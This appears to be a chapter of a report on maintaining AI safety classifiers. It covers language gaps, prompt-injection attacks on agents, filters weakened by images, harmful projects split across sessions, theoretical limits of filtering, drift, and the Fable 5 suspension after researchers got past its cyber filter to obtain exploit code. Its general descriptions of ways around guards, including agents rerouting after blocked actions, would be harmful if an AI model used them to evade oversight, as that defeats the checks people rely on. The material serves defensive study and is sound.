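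EU law now requires platforms to report accuracy for each official language. These figures would help, but many are still missing from the platforms' reports. Several platforms gave figures by country instead, which are a poor substitute because a figure for Belgium would mix Dutch, French and German.

More recent tests found similar problems in the moderation services that AI developers can buy. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five of these services with about five million queries. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. They wrongly flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed and replies to hate speech, and they missed hatred expressed indirectly. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others, but all five made both kinds of mistake. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more indirect insults,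 but it would also wrongly flag more posts by the people those insults target.

*RabakBench* (2025) tested about a dozen guard classifiers on material from Singapore in Singlish (the local form of English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and found large drops in performance. Singlish is a useful test because an operator might count it as English and never check it.

A gap in language coverage is most dangerous when the main model is fluent in a language and the small classifier screening it is not. If the main model can barely write Tamil, a harmful request in Tamil will probably produce a poor answer, and missing it may not matter much. Operators should therefore test both models in each language, and test the classifier again when a new main model gets better at languages the old one handled badly.

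### Why a content policy transfers poorly to actions

A guard trained to detect dangerous text may miss dangerous actions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of violations and on instructions an attacker might plant in an email or other material that an AI agent reads.

| Test | Violations flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Curated violations | 85% | 9% |
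| Injected instructions to agents | 54% | 10% |

The false positive rate hardly changed, so the guard had become worse at telling the two kinds of text apart, not just more lenient. The second test had only 35 injected instructions, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. Even 70% would be well below the result on the curated set. The test also used instructions without the rest of the agent's conversation, and a guard that saw more might do better.

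The drop probably occurs because content policies are based on what a text contains, while whether an action is right can depend on who asked for it. For example, "Send the March invoices to this address" is an ordinary task if the user typed it, but if the agent read it on a web page, obeying it could hand the company's accounts to a thief. No list of hazardous subjects covers this case, since invoices are not a hazardous subject.

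Ray tested this with 123 pairs of agent actions. The action and wording were identical within each pair, and only the source of the instruction changed, from the trusted user to untrusted material. A judge that looked only at the action could do no better than guess. A language model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and scored the other 108 as ties, and a model with half a billion parameters scored all 123 as ties. A guard for agents therefore needs information about where each instruction came from, and it must be capable enough to use that information. However, the pairs were artificial, and real agent records seldom label their sources so clearly.

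Some rules for agents don't need a classifier. Ray gives the example of an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. An ordinary program can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, or stop all messages after the user withdraws permission, because it only has to keep a count or record an event. But enforcing a rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires judging whether the text contains personal data. An operator should write the first kind of rule as code and use the classifier for rules that require judgment.

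Even code can't enforce every rule. Ray proves that a check that must decide before an irreversible action can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite point. Such a check can enforce "Never send more than $500 a day" but not "Every payment must eventually have a confirmation", because at the moment of payment the confirmation could still come later.

### Testing the agent with the filter switched on

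Blocking a request in a chat usually stops the attempt, but an agent whose action is blocked may try something else. A test on recordings of past runs therefore can't show what the guarded agent will do. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes under each of three conditions, with attackers' instructions planted in its material.

| Filter | Actions blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
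|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter filter stopped most attacks, but it did so by blocking nearly four in five actions. The milder filter had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, so it may have done nothing.

In a repeat of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict filter, and five succeeded only with it. In those five, the filter blocked an action and the agent then took a different course, in which the attack succeeded. The filter was still clearly worth having on this measure, but an operator would not have found the five new failures by replaying old logs.

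Attack success also varied widely between tasks, which the overall rate does not show. Without a filter, attacks succeeded in 25 of 105 episodes involving the chat program Slack and in none of 560 episodes of office work. The strict filter still blocked 85% of actions in the office tasks and cut the share of those tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. Using the filter only where attacks had succeeded would have avoided that loss, though a better attack might also work on the office tasks.

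Deliberate rewording is a further risk. One fixed addition to the text that 11 judges read raised the rate of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of them. None of the judges had been retrained to handle the addition, so the result is little evidence of how they would perform if they were. Still, an operator that tests only plain examples will overestimate its protection.

### Images and robots

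An image of the scene should help a filter for robots, since "turn on the stove" is safe in an empty kitchen but unsafe with a towel on the burner. Wang and colleagues tested this in simulated homes, using 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe ones altered with five known attack methods. When GPT-4o planned the robot's actions without a filter, 47.7% of the attacks led to the harmful outcome.

Two of the filters, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, could classify either text alone or text with the robot's camera image. Each could check the user's instruction or the robot's plan. The table gives the share of attacks in which the filter never intervened.

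| Filter and what it checked | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, instruction | 40.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan | 44.4% | 66.1% |
| EMBGuard, instruction | 33.1% | 64.1% |
| EMBGuard, plan | 38.0% | 66.2% |

Adding the image made every version miss more unsafe tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects made the filters more likely to answer "safe". Their figures support this, because the image also reduced false alarms. When Llama Guard checked plans, it blocked 21.7% of safe tasks without the image and 11.7% with it. Lowering the threshold for requests that include images might therefore restore some of the lost protection. An operator that turned on image input without changing the threshold would probably receive fewer complaints about blocked requests, even though the filter had become weaker.

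RoboSafe, which checks each movement just before the robot makes it, missed the fewest attacks (7.2%) but blocked 91% of safe tasks. With RoboSafe, the robot completed 11.3% of safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a filter. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, blocked only 3.4% of safe tasks but missed 80.5% of attacks.

These results come from a simulator, and GPT-4o is an old model that often failed at safe tasks too. A more capable robot would probably carry out more of the harmful instructions that reached it. The ranking of the filters may be more reliable than the percentages, because it stayed the same when the team replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3.2.

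### Projects spread over many requests

A classifier that judges each exchange separately can miss a harmful project spread across many exchanges, even if it judges each one correctly. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone working on a weapon, and that this person is three times as likely as other users to send each of ten kinds of technical request. One such request raises the chance that the account belongs to someone working on a weapon to about 3 in 100,000, which is still below the threshold of 1 in 20,000 in the earlier weapons example. The classifier should therefore allow each of the ten requests when it judges them separately.

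Taken together, they could mean much more. If each request is a separate piece of evidence, the odds multiply:

odds after *n* requests = starting odds × 3*ⁿ*

Ten independent requests multiply the odds by 59,049 and raise the probability to about 37%. But real requests overlap. A virologist who asks one question about a virus will probably ask the others too, for good reasons. If all ten carried only as much information as three independent ones, the odds would be 27 to 100,000. That would justify a closer look, but about 3,700 accounts would be innocent for every dangerous one.

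Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* warns that somebody could divide a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. That describes the risk fairly, but Anthropic's five biology cases don't document it. They show a related problem, that the worrying facts often lay outside the exchange.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the flagged grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, led to an investigation. The request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions. The platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The classifier had worked, but nobody could have learned these facts from the exchange it blocked.

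In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, weaker models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited help, mainly with clerical work and planning. The case is a good reason to include old models in a coverage check, since the company's strongest filter didn't screen any of the messages.

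The classifiers also let a user draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour with Claude Opus 5. The application proposed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. Knowing which gene to remove is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the virus. The classifiers did little to hinder two other cases, on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these cases involved new compounds with stated medical aims.

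Other parts of the report give better evidence of divided work. One group used Claude to build surveillance tools aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group spread the work over smaller tasks and later sessions. People developing software for conventional weapons also split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic doesn't give a detection rate for divided projects and can describe only the ones it found.

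### What account-level monitoring adds

Account-level monitoring looks at what a user has done over days or weeks, along with facts such as where the account connects from, which organisation it belongs to and what other accounts it resembles. It is too slow to stop the first answer, but it leaves time for human review.

An account's overall activity can reveal misuse that its individual messages don't. Anthropic found that a studio in China had used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. They talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks, while the apps claimed that everyone was human. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor the money-making. But sending 2.36 million messages in two weeks from a collection of dating profiles strongly suggests a commercial operation.

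Monitoring accounts also produces false positives. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning everyone connected with such an institution would therefore block mostly harmless work, so an institutional link is a reason to examine a project more closely but weak evidence that the project is harmful.

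An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. The orthopoxvirus application came from an account that a reseller had shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers. Combining their requests could make several innocent people look like one dangerous person, or hide one person's project among everyone else's requests. In the chikungunya case, the operator regained access within days of the ban. Where customers connect in ways that don't link one request to the next, as some of OpenAI's do, there may be no history to examine.

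Social platforms face a similar problem with networks of fake accounts. Meta and others remove such networks for their behaviour, even when no single post breaks a rule. It is legal, and may be sincere, for a hundred accounts to praise the same politician, but the accounts are deceptive if one office runs them all and presents them as strangers. A classifier that reads one post at a time can't detect this coordination, so the platforms learned to look for shared connections and timing.

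Their task is easier in one way, because fake accounts on a platform have to reach an audience. They post in public and often repeat or promote each other, so journalists and researchers can spot the pattern and report it. Accounts on an AI service hold private conversations and never need to interact with each other, so the operator has to find the links by itself, from registration details, network connections and the content of the work. It must also keep the conversations long enough to compare them, and ARC Prize was unwilling to test Fable 5 because of that kind of retention.

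### What theory says about the limits of filtering

Two theoretical papers argue that filters can't guarantee safety, however good the classifier. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour is acceptable. A filter therefore can't recognise all malicious code. The paper concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but points out that detecting malware is very hard in practice too.

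Their second result, which covers texts of limited length, assumes that the model can restate its answer using any reversible rule the user supplies, and that the user may know how to reverse the rule when the filter doesn't. It also assumes that a restated answer counts as forbidden if the reader can recover forbidden content from it. Any harmless-looking text could then stand for a forbidden one, so the only consistent policies for a filter that sees just the output are to permit every text or to permit none.

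This result concerns perfect filtering, so it doesn't show how often a real filter will fail, and real models make mistakes when they follow complicated rules. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the result doesn't cover filters that see the request and the answer together, and that they didn't consider filters that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic later adopted both kinds, the first as exchange classifiers and the second as probes. The paper's remaining argument, that a user can combine permitted answers into a forbidden one, still applies to exchange classifiers. But the user must know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, and for a weapon that is difficult to make, this knowledge may be most of the expertise they lack.

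*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove a limit on filters that check requests. Its main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests, there could be a model and a set of harmful requests that no filter much faster than the model could tell apart from the harmless ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are problems that take at least a certain amount of computing time to solve. Such a puzzle can hide a request's harmful meaning from the filter, which doesn't have time to solve it, while the model does.

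The assumption about speed is realistic, because the filters that companies deploy use far less computing power than the models they guard. The model in the proof is less realistic, since Ball and colleagues construct it for the purpose and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, and mention a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that cost more than $60 million. The warning is reasonable, but an operator can't judge from one such precedent how likely this particular weakness is.

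A second theorem covers filters that read both the request and the answer, as exchange classifiers do. It holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model, as long as the filter can't break cryptography. The theorem depends on a different assumption, that nobody involved can directly measure how harmful an answer is. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that if harm is easy to judge, an output filter is trivial to build.

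Filters with a narrow purpose can still be useful. A chemist can usually tell by reading an answer whether it contains instructions for making a known nerve agent, and a classifier can learn to approximate that judgement. But the text of an answer doesn't show whether a newly designed toxin will become a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion from its venom and toxin cases, and now argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

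## Maintaining the classifier as users, models and rules change

A classifier that passes every coverage test at launch can make far more mistakes a year later, even if nobody has changed it. This loss of accuracy, called drift, happens when language, users, models or rules change after training. An operator that notices drift has to find the cause before choosing a repair, because retraining on new slang won't fix errors caused by a policy change.

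### Four causes and their signs

Language changes on its own. A new nickname for a drug spreads, or an old insult becomes a greeting, and a classifier trained on last year's messages misclassifies both. People also change their wording deliberately to evade the filter. A new main model may phrase its answers differently or have abilities that the classifier's training examples didn't cover. The company or a regulator may also change the rules while the traffic stays the same.

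| Cause | Usual sign in the monitoring data |
|---|---|
| Changing language | Reviewers gradually find more errors, spread over many unconnected users |
| Deliberate evasion | Misses resemble each other and cluster in a few accounts, often soon after a block |
| New underlying model | Scores or flag rates jump on the day of the update |
| Changed rule | Scores stay the same, but reviewers applying the new policy disagree with them more often |

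The flag rate alone can't separate these causes. The earlier classifier, with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, produces about 1,450 flags on a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful. If evasion cuts its recall to 70%, the number drops to about 1,200. It would also drop to about 1,200 if recall stayed at 95% and about a quarter of the harmful requests stopped coming.

Running a fixed set of test texts through the classifier every night helps the operator tell what has changed. The verdicts should hardly change, so a sudden difference means that somebody has altered the classifier or its settings. If the verdicts hold steady while reviewers find more errors in fresh traffic, the users have probably changed. If reviewers relabel the old texts and reach different answers, either the rule or the reviewers have changed, as happened with Meta's figures for nudity on Instagram.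 To test a new main model, the operator has to send it the stored requests again and classify the new answers, because the old answers came from the old model.

Perspective API shows what can happen without such a check. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the service without announcing every update or letting users stay on an older version. When researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection, about 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, though the prompts were identical. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. A newspaper that kept its old threshold through such an update might have mistaken the change in scoring for a change in its readers' comments.

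### Adaptation on Instagram and TikTok

Platforms have dealt with evasion for much longer than AI companies have. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech found that after Instagram restricted tags used for posts promoting eating disorders, users switched to altered versions of the tags. According to the university's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide came up more often in posts under the altered tags than in the wider community.

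This comparison isn't enough to support the university's headline claim that banning words "makes it worse", because the people who kept posting after the restrictions may have been the most seriously ill to begin with. The study is better evidence that a platform that bans particular words then has to find the new words people use instead, and that the posts it misses can be the most worrying ones.

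Updating the list once would not have been enough either. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that altered spellings became more common over time. They point out that distinctive language also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. If so, some users would probably keep the new spellings even if Instagram lifted the ban, and evasion is harder to tell apart from ordinary language change than it appears in the table.

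The Georgia Tech team proposed leaving the tags searchable but first showing links to support groups, or suggesting search terms related to recovery. Milder responses like these give people less reason to change their vocabulary, so the platform can still find the posts. However, the posts also stay easy for everyone else to find.

TikTok users have also developed code words for subjects such as sex, suicide and violence, because they believe the platform suppresses posts that use the ordinary words. Many of them want to discuss these subjects harmlessly, so a classifier that learned to treat every code word as a sign of harm would wrongly block many of their posts.

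Somebody has to notice each new term, decide what the policy says about it, and label examples for the next round of training. Suppose 20 new terms a month appear in each of 24 languages. If each term takes an hour to investigate and needs 100 labeled examples at half a minute each, the work comes to 880 hours a month, a permanent expense equal to five to six full-time jobs.

An AI company may need fewer people to keep up with respelled words, since a guard model often recognizes a misspelling that gets past a word list. But it has a harder time discovering new ways of evading the classifier. On a platform, a tag is useful only if other users know it, so moderators can learn it by following the community. A chatbot user doesn't need a shared code, and a method that works may appear only in one private conversation.

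### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a deliberately broad cybersecurity filter, and had to withdraw the model three days later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

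Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call scheduled to discuss something else. The next day the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the national security concern in any detail. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

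On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed nothing unique to its strongest models. In its tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case within its safety margin.

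Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave her a copy. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research, and that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that Amazon's concern centred on "proofs of concept", pieces of code that security teams often use to understand and fix a flaw. Other experts told CyberScoop that nobody had shown that the bypass gave access to the dangerous new abilities that worried officials.

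The government's reasons are harder to assess because they are mostly second-hand. Officials complained of a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic handled the release, according to The Decoder, and one source thought the company's poor relationship with the government mattered more than the security risk. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't view other models as national security threats. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that those models could do the same things, unless officials were worried about what else the bypass might unlock.

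That worry would have been reasonable. Even if weaker models can match the answers Amazon obtained, someone could still have obtained more dangerous ones by the same method. Anthropic says it found no sign of this. It has the best access to the evidence, but it also had a strong interest in getting its product back.

Anthropic was also a little generous, by its own rules, in calling the case borderline. It lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, which the filter is supposed to block, and says separately that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that demonstrates an exploit seems to belong in these blocked categories rather than in the safety margin. The company's statement of 12 June mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it first mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June. On this reading, the classifier made a real mistake, but the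 mistake gave an attacker almost nothing.

### What the repair cost

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

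The 99% figure measures the classifier's recall on one known technique after training to detect it. That usefully confirms that the repair worked, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would detect a method that nobody has reported yet. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes a similar point, mentioning lingering questions about future jailbreaks.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no rate. Suppose programmers send Fable 5 ten million requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flags one more request in every thousand than the old one did. That makes 10,000 extra fallbacks a day. If each one costs a user $1 in time and annoyance, the change would be worth making only if it prevented more than $10,000 of damage a day.

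If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the repair prevents hardly any harm, because a criminal could get the same code from Haiku 4.5, so the cost rule gives little support for it. Anthropic's better reason was that the government had taken the model away, and a few more false flags did much less harm to users than having no model. Operators should record such reasons. Otherwise, an engineer who later wants to narrow the filter may assume that the extra blocks were stopping something dangerous.

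Uber's tests suggest that adding prohibitions often has this side effect. Pal and colleagues started with a list of what each AI agent was allowed to do. When they added a list of things to block, the share of forbidden messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share of legitimate messages blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. Rewriting the first list had worked better. A single earlier revision, based on the filter's mistakes, had cut the share of forbidden messages that got through from 9.9% to 4.7%, while wrongful blocks stayed about the same. Anthropic's August revision of its biology filter also relied on describing permitted uses more carefully.

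### Staff, reports and government testers

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving people from other teams. The increase was therefore not a response to Amazon's report, although the extra people presumably helped Anthropic retrain the classifier in under three weeks. Their previous work had to be reassigned or postponed.

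After the suspension, Anthropic announced a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The team would read what researchers send in, not users' conversations. Keeping one post staffed at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and closer to five with holidays and illness.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible bypasses of Fable 5's cyber filter. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant bypasses, and a chance to test the repairs independently. The 30-day data retention that put off ARC Prize also helps Anthropic find and fix bypasses, since engineers can't study one after the conversations are deleted. Anthropic says the policy has real drawbacks with customers.

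A reporting channel alone would not have prevented the suspension. Amazon reported the bypass to Anthropic, but a second account of it reached the White House, and the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious it was.

### The draft severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a finding on four axes and adds up the scores to get its level.

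| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can already do the same |
| Breadth | How many different targets or attacks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
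| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score CJS-0, yet because of it all users of a model lost access for almost three weeks. Officials who suspected that the bypass could unlock more would have scored capability gain, the first axis, higher. The scale wouldn't have settled this disagreement, but with it both sides would have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, which they could test.

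Because the scores are added, a technique that gives attackers little help can outrank one that gives them a lot. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a well-known trick that helps slightly with many tasks could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret technique that makes experts much more dangerous at one kind of attack could score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. The draft partly corrects for this by letting assessors raise the level, for example when the technique has already produced a critical flaw in widely used software or when no quick repair exists. They can't go below the calculated level, which stops a developer from lowering an unwelcome result afterwards, but not from scoring the axes leniently in the first place.

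A bypass becomes less serious over time as other tools gain the same capabilities, and more serious if somebody publishes it. An operator that uses the scale should therefore rescore its open findings every few months and consider removing any fix that now only blocks harmless users.

### When the supplier withdraws the service

An operator that gets its classifier from a supplier depends on that supplier to keep it running. Jigsaw's Perspective API will stop working after 31 December 2026. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and Jigsaw's wish to work on new challenges. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

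Websites that use Perspective must find a replacement or moderate without one. Researchers can't replace Perspective, because nobody will be able to check an old score or apply the same measure to new text. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections so that at least a fixed record survives. They also want Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the instructions it gave labellers.

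Microsoft has given its customers longer, about three years. It deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027 in favour of Azure AI Content Safety. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service gave a yes-or-no answer for each type of content, and its AI classifiers supported only English. The new one covers many languages and returns several levels of severity. A customer whose program needs a yes-or-no answer must now choose which level counts as a yes, a threshold that Microsoft used to set.

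The best time to make that choice is while both services still work. Suppose an operator runs both on the same 10,000 texts and adjusts the new one until each flags 400. If both flag the same 300, reviewers need to read only the 100 that only the old service flagged and the 100 that only the new one flagged. Those 200 texts show what users will notice after the switch. Once the old service closes, the operator can make this comparison only if it has saved the old scores.

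Moving to another vendor's service can recreate the same dependence. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's free moderation service offers one name for its latest model, and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's public data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. An operator that downloads an open-weight model can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but must then deal with new slang and attacks itself.

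### A maintenance schedule

Uber has published one of the more complete accounts of how to change a filter without breaking it. Uber mostly edits the written policy instead of retraining the model, and each change goes through these steps:

1. Someone copies the active policy and edits the copy, so the version in service stays as it was.
2. The team tests the copy on three sets of messages: clear cases that it must never get wrong, attacks and other difficult cases, and a sample of real traffic.
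3. A person who didn't propose the change reviews it.
4. The new policy runs in shadow mode on part of the live traffic, where its decisions don't affect users, and the team examines its disagreements with the old one.
5. The new policy takes effect for a limited share of traffic, and then for all of it. If it does worse, the team restores the old version.

Pal and colleagues require all near-copies and variants of an attack in the test messages to go into the same set, because a filter revised after one variant will look better than it is when tested on another. They also limit how many examples they take from any one source. Otherwise one user could influence what the filter learns to allow by sending thousands of similar messages.

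Uber also records the policy version with every decision. Without that record, an operator that finds an old wrongful block can't tell whether the current policy would cause it again.

The intervals in this schedule are only a starting point. A service with severe risks or fast-changing traffic would need shorter ones.

| When | Task |
|---|---|
| Every night | Run the fixed test texts and compare the verdicts with the previous night's |
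| Every week | Have two people label a sample of flagged and unflagged texts, and settle their disagreements |
| Before any change of main model, classifier or policy | Repeat the regression tests (the cases that used to come out right), then use shadow mode and a limited release |
| Every three months | Re-label part of the old test set under the current policy, score open bypasses again, and review old repairs |
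| Every year | Check suppliers' retirement notices and try out a replacement |

If two readers each spend a minute on every text, the weekly sample of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged texts takes only about 33 hours of reading in total, slightly less than one full-time job. The flagged half would estimate precision to within about four percentage points. The unflagged half is much less informative about rare harm. Even if the readers find nothing harmful in it, up to 0.6% of unflagged texts could still be harmful, which is six times the base rate in a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful. Some of the unflagged texts should therefore come from groups where misses are more likely, such as texts that scored just below the threshold and requests that followed a block. The operator has to analyse these separately, because including them would make the overall miss rate look too high.

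### Who pays for the upkeep

The developer pays for staff, labels and computing, but other people bear much of the burden. Programmers lose time to false flags, customers rewrite their software when a supplier retires a service, and outside researchers find faults, sometimes without a reward.

A free service also tends to depend on one funder, and it ends when that funder leaves. Jigsaw charged nothing for Perspective for nearly ten years, which helped the service spread and left its users without a substitute. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that several institutions share the cost of a successor, so that losing one would slow the work but not stop it. They concede that no lasting arrangement of this kind exists and that research grants usually end before the need for maintenance does. Meta set a precedent for a better handover in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing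 AI models, to the industry consortium MLCommons instead of closing it.

A company that buys a filter can settle some of these maintenance questions in the contract. It should ask how much notice it will get before the supplier changes the model, how long the old version will stay available for comparison, and whether it may keep the filter's scores. The contract should also state who labels new examples when the filter starts to fail, since a supplier that measures its filter only on its own test set may not notice the failure.

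## Judging how long the classifier will hold: what platform experience predicts

A filter's durability is how long it keeps acceptable error rates at a cost its operator will keep paying. That period can end because the filter stops working or the operator stops wanting it. Both have happened on social platforms, but some of their filters have lasted many years.

### Which platform filters lasted

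Matching known files has lasted best. A copy of an image of child sexual abuse breaks the rules whoever posts it and whatever they write underneath, so the software doesn't need to understand context. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent the US clearing house for such material more than 1.4 million reports of shared or re-shared abuse images and videos in that quarter. Meta later counted more than 2 million for the last quarter of the year. These figures suggest that matching is still heavily used, but they don't measure how much the platforms miss, and some of the reports may have come from other kinds of detection.

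Spam filters have lasted too, even though spammers constantly change their wording. People who get spam can click a button to report it, which gives the operator fresh labels every day. A wrongly flagged email usually goes to a folder where the recipient can still find it. Spam is profitable only in bulk, so a filter that stops most of it seriously hurts the spammer's business, even if some messages get through every day. Sending in bulk also helps the operator identify the spammer.

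Classifiers for hate speech, bullying and rudeness have needed much more repair. The same word can be an insult, a quotation or a joke between friends, and people invent new words when a platform restricts the old ones. An operator can also lose interest in a filter that still works, as Jigsaw has with Perspective.

Judging by platforms' experience, a filter lasts longer if its rule needs little context, its mistakes do little damage and its operator gets plenty of newly labelled examples. A filter for weapon instructions can have a fairly clear rule, but missing a violation could be disastrous, and the operator sees few real examples.

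### Meta's retreat from automated enforcement

In January 2025 Meta chose to narrow its automated enforcement. It would keep scanning for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but rely more on user reports for the rest. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who blamed automated scanning for "too many mistakes" and too much censorship.

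Meta audited its systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and worked on them while they were off. It gave other classifiers more information, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. The company had become less willing to put up with the classifiers' mistakes, and nothing in its account suggests that the classifiers had recently got worse.

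The digital rights group EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and mentioned reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It also hoped that Meta would loosen restrictions for everyone, not only on disputed topics in US politics.

Meta says it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by half by the end of March 2025. Removals fell as well. EMARKETER compares the first quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024 on Facebook and Instagram:

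| Type of content | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 7.4 million | 3.4 million | −54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | 5.1 million | −35% |
| Spam | 436 million | 366 million | −16% |

Meta probably made fewer mistakes partly because it removed less, as Social Media Today says of Meta's later reports. The figures don't show how much of the drop this explains, because the figure for mistakes covers only the United States and different kinds of removals fell by different amounts.

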